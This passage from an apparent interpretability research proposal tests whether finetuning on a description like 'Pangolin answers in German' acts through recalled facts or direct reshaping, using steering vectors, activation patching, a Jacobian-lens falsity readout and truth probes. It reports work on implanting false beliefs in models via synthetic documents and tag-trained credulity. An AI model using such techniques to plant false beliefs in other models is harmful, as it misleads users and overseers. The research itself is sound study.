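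This test would miss a push that only the name Pangolin triggers. Repeating the test with vectors from prompts that contain the name would detect such a push, but it would also detect anything the model retrieves when it reads the name.

Comparing the vectors by angle could be misleading. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for a single function from five random starting points, and the vectors had low similarity to one another even though they all solved the same task. A difference between the vectors from the affirmed and negated arms would therefore mean little unless repeated runs of the same arm gave similar vectors. It is better to compare the vectors' effects.

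Those effects also need a control. Removing a randomly drawn direction hardly affects a model, so almost any vector taken from real activations looks important by comparison. Minder and colleagues instead used as their control the difference between a model's activations at two random positions in ordinary chats, a kind of difference the model actually uses. They also found that broad chat training left little or no readable trace. A constant vector may therefore be typical of narrow finetuning, and an experiment with undiluted documents would be biased towards the direct-reshaping account.

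### Removing the stored fact

If a model answers in German because it retrieves a fact, removing that fact should stop the German answers. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* proposes a mechanism for this kind of recall. For example, a model finetuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. In the proposed mechanism, some components store the new fact as changes to their weights, while others retrieve the fact and process it. Researchers could undo the changes in the storing components and check whether the model still answers in German.

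If the model could no longer say what language Pangolin uses but still replied in German, recall of the fact could hardly be causing the German replies. If both abilities disappeared together, the result would be less clear, because the same weight changes might have supported both without the replies depending on recall.

A gentler test would block retrieval but leave the fact in place. Jang and colleagues did this by replacing the model's activations just before the answer. Inserting the activations from "The capital of X is" raised accuracy on the list prompt from 0% to 96%, and the reverse swap made a working prompt fail. Changing the activations at the country's name had no effect.

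Most of this effect came from a single direction. Adding it to the activations raised accuracy on the list prompt to 92%, and a direction from a model trained on birth years worked almost as well for capitals. The birth-year direction can't contain the capitals, so it must help the model retrieve facts stored elsewhere. A steering vector that restores a behaviour may therefore be switching recall on, so its success doesn't prove direct reshaping.

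The proposal for a chatbot experiment is to find a change to the activations that stops the affirmed model from reciting the description, then apply that change while the model replies as the chatbot. A model trained only on demonstrations should go through the same procedure. If that model also loses the behaviour, the intervention is damaging replies in general.

The negated arm would strengthen this test if the behaviour has two common options, such as single or double quotation marks in Python. Suppose training on "never uses double quotation marks" lowers their use from 50% to 30%. If the model is recalling the denial, blocking retrieval should raise the rate back towards 50%. If training has reshaped the behaviour directly, the rate should stay near 30%.

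Jang and colleagues worked mostly with a very small model and answers of a few words. A model writing a whole reply in German may draw on the description at many points, so intervening once before the first word might not be enough.

### Reading falsity from activations

Another approach is to check whether a model internally represents a claim as false. Sutradhar and Roger did this in their November 2026 study of models trained to believe whatever claim appears in a special tag. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words they would make more likely at the output. At each layer, they took the top ten words and counted those that signal falsehood, such as "wrong", "mistaken" and their Chinese equivalents.

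The table gives the average count in the middle and later layers of Qwen3-8B, just after the model processes a claim in the tag.

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | Another false claim | 0.324 |
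| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

Training on synthetic documents thus made the model process their claim much as it would a true one, while it still flagged other false claims. But part of the drop comes from training in general, since the count for a separate set of false statements outside the tag also fell, from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the models trained to believe the tag. Fitting a new lens to each trained model showed the same pattern.

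The readout also distinguishes models better than it distinguishes claims. The original model almost never stood by a false claim after two rebuttals, and the models trained on the tag did so about half the time, in line with their low counts. In the model that had only document training, the count didn't predict which claims the model would stand by, but it predicted this moderately well after additional reinforcement learning.

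The readout could distinguish cases in the control arms that the behavioural results cannot. The proposed test is to put "Pangolin answers in German" in each model's prompt and count the falsity words. A negated model that had stored the denial should show more of them than the mention-only model. If it did, but answered in German more often than the baseline, its behaviour would have shifted against the stored denial, which direct reshaping explains more easily than recall. If it answered in German less often but showed no extra falsity words, the update might have changed the behaviour without storing a denial for the model to recall.

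The prompt in this test contains the claim, so the test measures recognition rather than retrieval. A second measurement should be taken while the model answers an ordinary question, with only the name Pangolin in the prompt. Training on denials could also prime words such as "wrong" regardless of the subject, so a model trained on denials about Quokka would be a useful control.

Researchers would first need to check that their probe reads negated sentences correctly. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate true from false statements about which country a city is in. In the pretrained versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on plain statements scored true negated statements lower than false ones, by 1.28 standard deviations in one model and 1.43 in the other. The probe had apparently picked up whether the city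 and country belong together and ignored the "not".

Other probes could recover the truth of every negated statement from the same models, so the models did contain this information. After supervised finetuning, the plain-statement probe gave the correct sign in both, at 0.69 and 3.05. In a model without that finetuning, a probe of this kind might score "Pangolin never answers in German" as if it were "Pangolin answers in German", and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the negation.
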